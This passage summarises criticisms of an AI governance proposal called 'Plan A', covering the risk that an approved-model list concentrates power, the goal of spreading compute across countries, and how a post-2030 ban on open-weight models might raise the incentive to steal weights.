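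Friedman worries that AI could further concentrate power in China's Party-state, a risk he thinks Plan A overlooks. An approved-model list could add to that concentration in any country, because whoever controls the list decides which models people may use. Plan A is meant to spread power by requiring companies to publish their methods and giving other countries a share of the chips. Plan A projects that this will produce about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the rest.

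Plan A would ban the training of new models with published weights after 2030, partly because nobody can add safeguards to a model that anyone can download and change. Plan A says it would still work without this ban. The ban would remove the free alternatives that now limit the value of stolen weights, which would give thieves more reason to steal a model that 1,000 hidden chips could run.
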